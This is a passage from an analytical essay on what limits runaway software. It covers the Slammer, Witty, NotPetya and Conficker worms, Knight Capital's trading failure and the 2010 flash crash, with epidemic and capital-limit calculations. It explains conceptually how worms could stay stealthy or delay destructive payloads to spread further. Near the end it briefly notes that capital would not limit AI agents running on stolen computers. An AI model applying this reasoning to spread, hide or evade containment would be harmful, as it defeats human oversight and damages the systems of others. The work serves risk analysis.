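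South Korea had less protection of this kind, and online services failed across the country. It had nearly 12 percent of the infected hosts, many of them on fast connections, and the worm filled its international links. APSTAR's *Analysis on Internet shutdown by slammer worm on Jan. 25th*, which summarizes a report by the Korean government, adds that the country had no root server of its own and that its domestic name servers were overloaded.

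People ended the congestion, but too late to stop the spread. The worm's packets were easy to recognize and all went to port 1434, a numbered entry point that few important services used, so operators could block the port with little harm to other traffic. If the worm had attacked ordinary web traffic instead, blocking that traffic might have done more damage than the worm. Aldridge and colleagues found that the worst was over between 09:00 and 10:00 Universal Time, about four hours after the start, and that few traces remained after 14:00.

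DePaul later limited this type of outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second on each 100-megabit connection. An infected machine could no longer fill the university's link, and the operators could spot it when it reached the limit. Many of the blocks on port 1434 were still in place 20 years later, when Kristoff monitored about 300 systems for several weeks and saw no Slammer packets.

### No payload, no files and a faulty random-number generator

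Slammer had no destructive payload, but Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analyzed it, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. If Slammer had started erasing disks after ten minutes, it would have hit nearly all of its 75,000 or more hosts, and their owners would have had to restore databases from backups, if they had any.

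The worm also existed only in memory, so shutting down a server removed it. An unpatched server could catch it again as soon as it was back online, so the staff at Davis-Besse disconnected theirs, installed the patch and then reconnected it. Many other operators did the same, with few lasting effects. Being able to remove the worm by shutting down made recovery much easier, but it didn't limit the number of infections, because hardly anyone restarted a server in the first ten minutes.

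The flaws in the random-number generator mattered less than one might expect. It produced each new address by multiplying the previous one by a constant and adding a second constant. The worm's author got the second constant wrong and failed to clear some leftover data. As a result, two of the address's 32 binary digits never changed in any given copy of the worm, and no copy could reach more than a quarter of all addresses.

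But each copy took its starting number from the time since its host had last started, so different copies covered different parts of the internet. Together they were about equally likely to try any address. Copies also wasted little time on repeated addresses, since one making 4,000 guesses a second would need about three days to get through a quarter of all addresses. The measured spread shows no sign that the mistakes limited the worm, although the San Diego Supercomputer Center describes them as a significant handicap. By contrast, the random-number bug in the first version of Code Red did limit that worm's spread.

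The two main limits were the number of vulnerable servers, which the worm's author could not control, and the congestion, which resulted from a design that sent packets as fast as possible. Neither came from a defect in the code. A more careful author could have avoided the congestion and the alarm it raised. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that stopped scanning after ten minutes could have stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Just identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

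In *Remembering SQL Slammer*, Kristoff thinks that the worm's author meant to add a delay between packets and released the worm by accident. This remains a guess, because Moore and colleagues found almost no clues to the author's motive. Kristoff adds that most criminals who wrote worms learned to build in such delays after several more worms had overloaded the networks they were spreading through.

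## Witty, NotPetya and Conficker: two worms that destroyed their hosts and one that spared them

Neither the Morris worm nor Slammer had a destructive payload, and overload caused most of the harm they did. A worm designed to damage its hosts should reach fewer machines the more damage it does to each one, because a disabled host can't infect others and its owner soon notices that something is wrong.

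In practice, this trade-off has offered little protection. Witty and NotPetya destroyed data on their hosts but infected most of the machines within their reach before those hosts failed. Conficker left its hosts working and remained on millions of them for years.

| | Witty | NotPetya | Conficker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appeared | March 2004 | June 2017 | November 2008 |
| Hosts | About 12,000 | Uncertain, perhaps hundreds of thousands | More than 5 million |
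| Effect on a host | Gradual corruption of the disk | Computer unusable after a restart | Little that the owner would notice |
| Time before hosts stopped | Half within 12 hours | 10 to 60 minutes | No set end |
| Time to spread | About 45 minutes | About an hour within a company | Weeks or more |

### How long a host has to last

Suppose that each copy of a worm makes r new copies a minute at the start, and that its host fails T minutes after infection. The reproduction number is then

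R = rT

The worm dies out if T is shorter than 1/r, the time a copy needs to replace itself, which is about 1.44 early doubling times. If T is longer and failed hosts stay out of action, the share z of vulnerable hosts that the worm eventually reaches follows from a standard equation for epidemics:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The worm reaches 58 percent of vulnerable hosts at an R of 1.5, 80 percent at an R of 2 and 94 percent at an R of 3. A payload therefore greatly reduces the worm's reach only if it disables hosts within about three times the replacement time. Waiting longer than that adds very few hosts.

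A fast worm can destroy its hosts very soon after infecting them and still spread widely. An early copy of Slammer took about nine seconds to infect another server. Ignoring congestion, a version that destroyed each server after 26 seconds would still have reached 94 percent of its targets. Code Red, at 1.8 infections an hour, would have needed its hosts to last 100 minutes to reach the same share.

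### Witty: gradual damage in a small population

Witty attacked firewall programs made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). It began to spread on the evening of March 19, 2004, one day after ISS announced the flaw it exploited and released corrected versions. Shannon and Moore tracked the worm with a network telescope that covered about one internet address in 256. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (2004), they estimate that it infected at most 12,000 computers, nearly all of the vulnerable ones.

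Each copy repeated the same two steps:

1. It sent 20,000 packets to random addresses.
2. It overwrote a randomly chosen part of the hard disk with about 65 kilobytes of other data.

This continued until somebody restarted the computer or it crashed for good.

With 12,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, about one guess in 358,000 could succeed. A round of 20,000 packets produced 0.056 new infections on average, so a copy needed about 18 rounds to infect one new host. If the first write had destroyed the host, the outbreak would have ended almost at once. The 110 infected hosts that the telescope recorded in the first ten seconds would have led to only six or seven more infections.

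But a single write rarely destroyed a host. Eighteen writes changed about 1.2 megabytes, on disks that typically held tens of gigabytes. Half the hosts were still active after 12 hours. In that time, a host sending at the average rate of 357 packets a second would have completed about 770 rounds, 43 times as many as it needed to replace itself while targets were plentiful. Most hosts were slower than average, but even one sending 60 packets a second would have completed 130 rounds, seven times as many as it needed.

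The worm found nearly all its targets long before then. Shannon and Moore put the peak at about 45 minutes after the start. The logistic equation gives a similar time. If Witty started from the 160 hosts they counted after 30 seconds, and each host sent 970 packets a second, the average at the height of the spread, it would have reached 90 percent of 12,000 hosts in 40 minutes. The payload shortened the outbreak without reducing its reach. Network filtering and cleaning also helped end it, but Shannon and Moore believe crashes were the main reason the number of active hosts fell so fast.

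Witty could have destroyed its hosts much faster and still spread. If hosts had lasted 54 rounds on average, each would have infected an average of three others (an R of 3), and 54 rounds took less than 20 minutes at the peak rate.

The number of people who used these firewalls was the actual limit on Witty's spread. These users were more careful than most, since they had installed a firewall. Witty confirmed Moore and colleagues' estimate that a fast worm could infect all of a population this small in under an hour.

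Researchers disagree about how the worm started so quickly. Shannon and Moore calculate that random guessing from one machine could not plausibly have infected 110 hosts in ten seconds. They infer that the attacker had a list of vulnerable computers or had already broken into some. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) argues instead that the US Department of Defense probably used the vulnerable programs to monitor about a tenth of all internet addresses, so one of the attacker's first random packets would have infected a monitoring computer, which then quickly infected others like it. Starting from 110 hosts instead of one saved Witty almost seven doublings, or about half an hour.

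Mikko (2004) also questioned the estimate of 12,000 hosts in *Witty once more*, a post for the security company F-Secure. He argued that many machines corrupted themselves before they could become visible on the internet. This seems unlikely, because each copy sent 20,000 packets before its first write to the disk, and the telescope should have received about 78 of them. He argued more convincingly that some infected computers sat behind additional firewalls that would have blocked their packets. Unconfirmed reports of large outbreaks inside company networks also suggest an undercount.

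### NotPetya: an hour to spread, then a restart

On June 27, 2017, attackers sent NotPetya to Ukrainian companies through the update system of M.E.Doc, tax software that many of the companies used. The following February, the British and US governments blamed the Russian military (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). Russia denies responsibility.

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018), the code had no way to register keys that the attackers could later have used to unlock a victim's files. The attackers evidently aimed to destroy data.

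Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) describes how the worm worked. In general terms, it went through three stages on each computer:

1. It scheduled a restart for a random time 10 to 60 minutes ahead.
2. Until then it copied itself to other computers on the same network, using stolen logins and two Windows flaws that Microsoft had patched in March.
3. After the restart it encrypted the index that the computer needed to find its files, which made the machine unusable.

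The delay gave the worm enough time to spread. Microsoft's *Overview of rapid cyberattacks* (2018) reports that many victims lost most or all of their computers in about an hour. One of them lost about 62,000 servers and workstations in a global network. If that outbreak began with a single copy, the copies must have doubled about 16 times within the hour, or once in less than four minutes. A copy would then have replaced itself in under six minutes, which is less than even the shortest delay. With an average delay of 35 minutes, R would have been about six.

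This calculation is rough because the worm spread unevenly. A copy that stole an administrator's login could reach many machines at once, while other copies found nothing useful. In the cases Microsoft investigated, the worm spread mostly through stolen logins. These also let it infect patched computers, and one organization that had patched 97 percent of its machines still had infections throughout its network.

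Microsoft (2017), writing two days after the attack, thought instead that the restart had reduced the attack's reach. The worm did not run again afterward, so each copy had an hour at most to spread. Microsoft cited a count of fewer than 20,000 affected machines, over 70 percent of them in Ukraine. That count was far too low, since one network alone lost 62,000 machines. It presumably covered only computers whose security software reported to Microsoft, and a computer that NotPetya had disabled could not report. The restart may have kept the worm from crossing slow or rare connections between organizations, but it did not save the networks that the worm entered.

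### What kept NotPetya from spreading further

NotPetya's spread was limited mainly because it searched only internal networks for targets. An organization with no connection to an infected network was therefore fairly safe, even if its own computers were vulnerable. Kryptos Logic's *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017) described this limit early and concluded that the attackers must have used something like a software update to infect so many organizations at once.

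According to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, the attackers probably chose this design to keep the worm on target. But international companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere, so the worm spread from Ukraine to the rest of the company. The advertising firm WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems.

People also imposed limits. In ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*, the company's security chief recalls having seconds to decide whether to do so after an alert about one infected device there. Probably few victims had both the warning and the authority to act that fast.

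NotPetya spared the data on certain shared storage systems because the part of it that ran after the restart lacked the software needed to reach them. Microsoft thinks this saved many companies from even worse damage. A more careful programmer could have added that software, whereas the restriction to internal networks was probably deliberate.

### Where the $10 billion estimate comes from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed the assessment to Wired in 2018.

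Public records support about half of it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative traced losses of $4.9 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia whose reported losses add up to $1.8 billion. The drug company Merck had the largest loss on that list, about $670 million. The tallies differ partly because one puts the delivery company FedEx's loss at $1 billion and the other at $400 million.

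Ukraine's share of the damage is also disputed. Axios cites the security company ESET as saying that 80 percent of the damage occurred there, which would be $8 billion. But The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the harm to Ukraine at $560 million at most, and even that may be too high. The 80 percent probably refers to the number of affected systems, as it does in Minárik, rather than to financial losses, most of which occurred outside Ukraine.

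Many companies with no infected computers also lost money. Crosignani and colleagues compared firms that bought from the eight victims with similar firms that did not, and estimated that these customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct losses. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Adding the direct losses brings the total to $9.1 billion. This is close to the White House figure, but the match may be a coincidence because it is unclear what the White House counted. Some of the customers' lost business presumably went to competitors, so the world as a whole lost less than this total.

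Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers of the victims' customers. The affected direct customers used cash reserves and bank credit lines to maintain their investment and employment. This cash and credit absorbed a shock that might otherwise have spread from firm to firm.

The victims could recover too, though with difficulty. At some companies the attack disabled the backup systems and the servers that held recovery instructions. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. In the meantime, staff did much of the company's work by hand, and volumes fell by only 20 percent. Maersk lost $300 million, or about $6,000 per reinstalled machine, which is roughly a third of the average loss per machine that Halstead and Righetti estimate for NotPetya. Uncertainty about how many machines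 the worm infected may explain part of the difference.

### WannaCry: a limit in the worm's own code

WannaCry, which had appeared in May 2017, used one of the same Windows flaws as NotPetya but searched the whole internet for targets. Microsoft judged NotPetya less widespread but more damaging to the organizations it hit.

NotPetya, the next major outbreak, came six weeks after WannaCry. It also had no switch like the web address that had halted most of WannaCry's damage within hours. SC Magazine's *Petyawrap is WannaCry's honey badger upgrade* reported that readers could block the worm in various ways, but that no single action would disable every copy.

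The publicity around WannaCry led many organizations to rush to install the missing patch. Microsoft thinks this is probably why NotPetya spread more through stolen logins than through the flaws the patch fixed. An outbreak with obvious symptoms can therefore make it harder for the next worm to spread, at least if that worm depends on the same weakness.

### Conficker: millions of working hosts

Conficker infected Windows computers that lacked a patch released in October 2008, but did not damage them. It let its makers install other programs later, which turned the infected computers into a botnet, a group of machines that someone else can control remotely.

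The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) is a history of the response to the worm, commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 participants. It describes Conficker as unusually good at staying in the background. The worm used little computing power and bandwidth, which helped it go unnoticed because many people recognize an infection when their computer slows down. Later versions also turned off security software and blocked websites that offered help with removing the worm.

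An F-Secure employee estimated that Conficker had infected 15 million computers at its peak. Others found this too high, but nearly everyone agrees on more than 5 million. A year after the worm's release, its first two versions were still running on between 5 and 13 million computers, and cleaning efforts had made no visible difference. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that the code was still on infected machines in January 2011, although defenders had cut it off from its makers.

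Conficker's makers fixed its weaknesses quickly. The first version fetched a file from an outside website to work out where computers were located. When that file moved, the spread may have slowed. The second version, released 38 days after the first, included the file. It could also spread through weak passwords and USB drives, which brought it onto computers it would not otherwise have reached.

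Conficker's early versions generated 250 web addresses a day from a formula and contacted them for instructions. Researchers worked out the formula, and a group of companies and volunteers, later called the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked the addresses first. In early 2009 the makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, of which each computer tried 500. The defenders had to block all of them, with help from more than 100 countries, because the makers could have used a single missed address to reach about 1 percent of the infected computers that day. Those computers could then have passed an update to others, because the new version also let infected machines exchange programs directly.

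### How little the operators did with it

In April 2009, the makers used this access to install a program that sent spam and tried to frighten people into buying fake antivirus software. This was a modest use of a botnet that security researchers had feared could disrupt entire countries. An update removed itself on May 3. The Rendon Group suggests that the makers had rented the botnet to another criminal group.

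The Working Group deserves some of the credit for this, but probably not all of it. Its members' greatest success, in their view, was keeping the makers from controlling the botnet, and the block seems to have held for the millions of computers with early versions. But nearly a million computers had received the newer version, and the makers showed in April that they could still install programs on those. They could presumably have installed one that erased disks. At NotPetya's average of $17,000 per system, erasing them all would have cost up to $17 billion. The cost would probably have been lower, since many infected computers belonged to people with unlicensed copies of Windows, and losing a home computer costs less than stopping a factory.

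Nobody knows why the makers held back. The attention may have scared them off, or they may have been waiting for a buyer. Some researchers thought Conficker was a diversion or a test of defenses. The Rendon Group remarks that the makers did not seem to have tried their hardest.

A financial motive would explain much of the restraint. Someone who rents out infected computers needs them to keep working without their owners noticing the infection. This motive does not restrain an attacker who wants to cause destruction. NotPetya's attackers collected only about $10,000 in ransom in the first week and did not seem to need the money.

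Conficker and Slammer stayed mild because nobody used them to do more damage, so they don't show how much harm the same access could have done. Operators' restraint is neither a self-limiting factor nor an imposed limit, because nothing prevented the operators from doing more.

### Symptoms that came too late or not at all

These worms show that how much conspicuous symptoms protect against a program depends on its design. The Morris worm overloaded computers, which alerted people within hours. NotPetya's symptoms were much worse, but most of them appeared only after the restart, when the worm had finished using that computer. Witty slowed down internet connections from the start, yet it infected the vulnerable computers before people could respond.

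Conficker caused few symptoms. Specialists noticed it early enough to organize a defense, but cleaning the infected computers depended on millions of owners who had no obvious reason to act. Symptoms therefore limit an outbreak only if they appear early enough and are noticed by someone who can act on them.

### The outbreaks missing from the record

Historical cases probably make symptoms look like a more dependable limit than they are, because people are more likely to record an outbreak they notice. Suppose half of all outbreaks are noisy, and researchers document 90 percent of the noisy ones but only 10 percent of the quiet ones. The record would then contain nine noisy outbreaks for every quiet one, and someone who relied on it would conclude that runaway programs nearly always cause noticeable symptoms.

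Measurement methods add to this bias. A network telescope records worms that guess addresses across the whole internet, which is why the figures for Slammer and Witty are so detailed. NotPetya searched only internal networks, so a telescope could not count its hosts. Estimates range from under 20,000 to the nearly 600,000 implied by Halstead and Righetti's cost per system. Researchers could follow Conficker because its hosts kept contacting addresses that defenders controlled.

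Experts at the time were more worried about quieter programs. Shannon and Moore warned in 2004 that a much stealthier botnet could exploit any weakness that a worm could, and they considered botnets the greater threat. One researcher told the Rendon Group that some other malware was doing far more tangible damage than Conficker, through spam, identity theft and attacks on websites. Delayed discovery is also a problem with newer systems, as some of the AI incidents of 2026 came to light only months later.

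The record also leaves out many failures that ended early, because a worm that dies out after infecting three machines, or a faulty program that crashes before it does any harm, rarely gets a name or a study. These omissions make self-limiting factors look weaker at the start of an outbreak than they are. Quiet outbreaks are missing too, which makes symptoms look like a stronger limit than they are. The known cases can show how a particular limit worked, but we can't count them to estimate how often it would hold.

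## Knight Capital and the flash crash: losses bounded by capital

A faulty trading program, unlike a worm, uses up its owner's money. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US stocks, lost more than $460 million to such a program on August 1, 2012. Knight's capital limited how much it could lose, but its staff stopped the program while the firm still had most of that capital.

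The flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, exposed a weakness of such limits. High-frequency trading firms kept their own losses small by refusing to hold large positions, which made prices fall further.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

Most of the detail about Knight comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight's order router took in customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the exchanges. The failure had been nine years in the making:

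1. The router had a function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until it had counted enough trades to fill the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg then had no way to stop when an order was full, but Knight did not test it again.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors. The code reused the flag, a marker on each order, that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
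4. On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which sent small orders without end.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order, or 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each.

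Power Peg could run on eight servers at most and did not copy itself, so Knight's losses came from a very fast stream of orders rather than from exponential growth like a worm's.

### The loss per minute and the firm's capital

When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. In the other 74 stocks, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and now had to buy.

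Knight lost most of the money when it closed these positions. Popper (2012) explains in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that Knight's own buying had pushed up the prices of many stocks, so it had to sell the shares for less than it had paid. The total loss was about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Knight first reported a loss of $440 million, then raised the figure to $461.1 million, including related costs, in its third-quarter results (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

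Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. Knight Capital Group's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2012), gives the firm's capital on June 30, a month before the failure. The table compares the loss with that capital.

| Measure of capital | Amount | Share of it that Knight lost | Time to lose it all at a steady pace | Time if losses accelerate |
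|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $365 million | 126 percent | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Equity without goodwill and other intangible assets | $1,064 million | 43 percent | 104 minutes | 68 minutes |
| All equity | $1,497 million | 31 percent | 146 minutes | 81 minutes |

Equity is the value of a firm's assets minus its debts. The last column assumes that the loss grows with the square of the time, because a position twice as large may also have moved prices twice as far. Both columns are estimates, and together they suggest that Knight had between about 20 minutes and an hour left before it lost everything it could have sold to pay its debts.

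The loss was larger than Knight's cash, but running out of cash would not have stopped the orders. US stock trades at the time settled after three business days, so payment for Wednesday's trades was due the following Monday. In the meantime Knight could trade on credit, and its unwanted positions reached 4.4 times its equity. An SEC rule required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded preset capital limits, but Knight had no such block for the firm as a whole.

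Knight nearly failed with more than two thirds of its equity left. Customers and trading partners lost confidence in it, and Knight Capital Group (2012) told shareholders in a notice that the resulting shortage of cash would have threatened its survival. The share price fell by 32 percent on Wednesday and another 63 percent on Thursday. On Monday, August 6, six firms invested $400 million: Jefferies, Blackstone, GETCO, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade (Knight Capital Group, 2012). In return they received preferred shares convertible into about 73 percent of the company.

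Losses well below a firm's equity can thus stop it from operating, because others lose confidence and stop dealing with it. But at Knight this loss of confidence took days to develop, and the runaway program had caused the losses in only 45 minutes.

### What stopped the orders

Knight stopped the orders itself, so this limit was imposed. The SEC order does not record who stopped them or how. The only further detail in Knight's quarterly report is that the firm removed the software from its systems.

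Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades the system could not match to a customer's order.

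Knight's staff still took 45 minutes to stop the router, partly because the account also held positions from other sources and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The program that displayed the firm's positions fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not show the limits Knight had set. Knight also had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

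Technicians trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Staff at the MIT Media Lab had also misread the Morris worm at first, but their mistake did not spread the worm to more machines.

The account had a limit of $2 million that no software enforced. At the average pace of about $2.5 million a second, Knight's positions passed this limit within the first second. If the router had stopped there and Knight had lost the same 7 percent, the failure would have cost about $140,000. But the account held several kinds of positions, so a hard limit might have interrupted legitimate trading on other days.

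### What the SEC order can and cannot explain

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, an essay by a software engineer, raises an objection that applies to calculations like this one. It argues that the SEC's order only compares Knight's conduct with the agency's rules, which is a regulator's job but does not explain an accident. Statements about what people should have done don't show why their actions made sense to them at the time. The order also focuses on failures, so it omits anything Knight's engineers did well during the diagnosis.

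The settlement adds to this problem because no court tested the SEC's findings. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying them, in what SEC (2013) called the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

The order also includes little about outside causes. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the NYSE had changed its trading rules 35 times that year, and that the SEC had approved the new program for small investors only a month before it started. Some experts blamed this pace for Knight's trouble. The pace is at most part of the explanation, because Knight's competitors faced the same deadline and do not seem to have had similar problems.

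This is a strong objection to the claim that a second technician's check would have prevented the failure. It matters less for the size and timing of the loss, which Knight's own filings largely confirm. The size and timing are the figures needed to judge whether capital was the limit.

Smaller failures of this kind were common. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed people at more than 30 firms and exchanges after Knight's loss. According to IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012), every exchange and two thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one errant algorithm. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to set its prices. It corrected that system but did not review the others. Few of these cases became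 public, so Knight's loss is weak evidence of the typical size of a trading failure.

### Who would have paid for a larger loss

Shareholders pay first when a trading firm loses money. At a loss of $10.2 million a minute, a full trading day of six and a half hours would have cost Knight about $4 billion, or $2.5 billion more than its equity, though an exchange or the clearing house would presumably have stopped it from trading before then.

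A clearing house guarantees that the buyer and seller in each trade get what they are owed. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) does this for US stocks and backs its guarantee with deposits from its members, as Markets Media's *Clearing Thrust Into Spotlight* describes. Knight cleared most of its own US stock trades, so no other broker stood between it and the NSCC.

If Knight had defaulted, the people it had traded with would still have received their money or shares. Under the rule described in a 2018 SEC notice, the NSCC first uses the failed member's own deposit and other resources. If these are not enough, the remaining members share the loss in proportion, each up to a cap, according to training material from the NSCC's parent company, DTCC. The details may have been different in 2012. Knight's lenders, who held about $406 million of long-term debt, could also have lost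 money.

Taxpayers bear part of a loss even when the firm can afford it. Tax benefits reduced Knight's third-quarter loss from $602.9 million to $389.9 million.

### Why part of a trading loss is a transfer

Suppose Knight's router bought 100 shares for $11 each when they were worth $10, and Knight later sold them for $10. Knight lost $100, but the trader who sold it the shares at $11 gained $100. This kind of loss moves money from one trader to another without destroying anything.

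Most of those who gained from Knight's mistake kept their gains. The Trade reported the next day that the NYSE had reviewed trading in 148 stocks but canceled trades in only six. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other traders who bought these stocks at inflated prices lost money to the sellers, and those losses never appeared in Knight's accounts.

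Some of the cost was real. Knight's fall in market value gives a rough idea of how much investors thought the firm had lost beyond the trades. Popper's percentages imply that its shares were worth about $1 billion on Tuesday and $250 million on Thursday evening, a decline about $290 million larger than the trading loss. The difference presumably reflects the customers that investors expected Knight to lose and the cost of raising new capital, though competitors would have gained some of the lost business.

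A dollar of Knight's loss therefore did less harm to the world as a whole than a dollar of NotPetya's damage. When a worm makes a company's computers unusable, the company loses hours of work that nobody else gains.

### The flash crash: a sale that fed on its own volume

Knight's failure began with a defect. In the flash crash, a program that was working as designed set off an unintended fall in prices. A Chicago Fed paper on high-speed trading warns of this kind of chain reaction, in which one runaway algorithm triggers others.

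The main account of the flash crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was a hedge for shares it owned.

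The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule slows selling when trading is light and speeds it up when trading is heavy, on the assumption that heavy trading means many willing buyers. On May 6 the program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same asset manager had taken more than five hours.

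Trading volume was a poor guide to demand because much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms protect themselves by holding few contracts, and on May 6 they rarely held more than about 3,000 between them. At first they bought from the asset manager, until they held about 3,300 contracts, worth some $180 million, or only 4 percent of what the manager planned to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these contracts, which added to the pressure on prices.

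Other buyers were disappearing at the same time. By 2:45 p.m. the outstanding orders to buy E-Minis were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the amount that morning. The fast traders mostly traded contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

The selling program counted all of this as volume. Under the 9 percent rule, those 27,000 contracts alone would have required it to sell about 2,400 more in the next minute, twelve times the number the fast traders had added to their holdings. The price of an E-Mini fell more than 5 percent in less than five minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points before it recovered.

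### The dispute over the cause

The exchange operator CME Group (2010) denied that this sale had caused the crash. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. The seller, Waddell & Reed, also denied that its trades had disrupted the market, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

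But comparing the sale with total volume understates its size, because the same contracts changed hands many times. A better measure is the number of contracts the fast traders could hold, and the sale was more than 20 times that number. Its size does not make it the only cause of the crash, since many other investors were selling too.

*The Flash Crash*, a presentation by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, uses records of individual trades to show that the fast traders behaved on May 6 much as they had on the three days before, with small holdings and high volume. It concludes that they did not cause the crash. This is consistent with the regulators' account, because the firms could make the fall worse without changing their behavior. A holding limit of a few thousand contracts works well on a normal day but leaves almost no room to absorb a sale of 75,000.

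The limits protected the firms. A 5 percent fall on $180 million of contracts would cost them about $9 million in total. Investors who had to sell at the bottom lost far more.

### How a five-second pause ended the fall

At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers automatically stopped all trading in E-Minis for five seconds, under a rule that applies when the next trades would move the price too far. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

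CME Group credits the pause for the recovery. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' report and the timing both support its account. The asset manager had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause began. Its program sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising quickly. The sale alone was therefore not enough to push prices down once buyers returned.

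Without the pause, the fall would probably still have ended eventually, because the program had a fixed number of contracts to sell and low prices attract buyers. Nobody knows how much further prices would have fallen first.

Individual stocks had no comparable pause, and some kept falling after the futures had turned. Many firms' trading programs had shut down when prices moved sharply so that staff could check for errors. This was sensible for each firm but left few buyers in the market. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholder quotes that dealers never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m.

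A firm that switches off its own program removes its buy orders while others continue to sell, whereas the exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. Nobody could lose money by waiting during the exchange's pause.

### When finite capital limits harm

Let K be a runaway program's own capital, B the amount it can borrow or steal, and c its net cost per minute. If it stops when the money is gone, its longest possible running time is

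T = (K + B) / c

If it also does harm worth h per minute to others, the total harm to them is at most

h × (K + B) / c

Knight had equity of $1,497 million and was losing $10.2 million a minute, so with no new money T is 146 minutes, as shown in the table. This limit works only under three conditions.

Capital limits a program only if the program pays for its own actions. If someone else pays, its cost c is close to zero and it can run almost indefinitely. Money never limited Slammer because the worm used its hosts' electricity and internet connections, and for the same reason it would not limit AI agents that run on stolen computers. A program that earns more than it spends does not have this limit either.

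For capital to limit an AI agent's losses, the agent must be unable to borrow or steal more. Knight's positions grew to several times its equity because other firms gave it credit and the clearing house guaranteed its trades. If Knight's Power Peg code had still been running when the $400 million rescue arrived, the new money would have covered another 39 minutes of losses. Credit limits solve this problem only if a computer enforces them before each order goes out.

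Finally, the program must harm others only by spending money. Knight came fairly close to meeting this condition, since it could hurt other traders only through its trades, although these also moved prices for people who had never dealt with Knight. Capital is a much weaker limit on harm that is cheap to cause. A faulty trading program that has $10,000 and cannot borrow can lose at most $10,000, but a program that deletes other people's files for a tenth of a cent each could delete 10 million of them with the same budget.

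## The North American blackout of 2003: a cascade stopped by protective shutdown and distance

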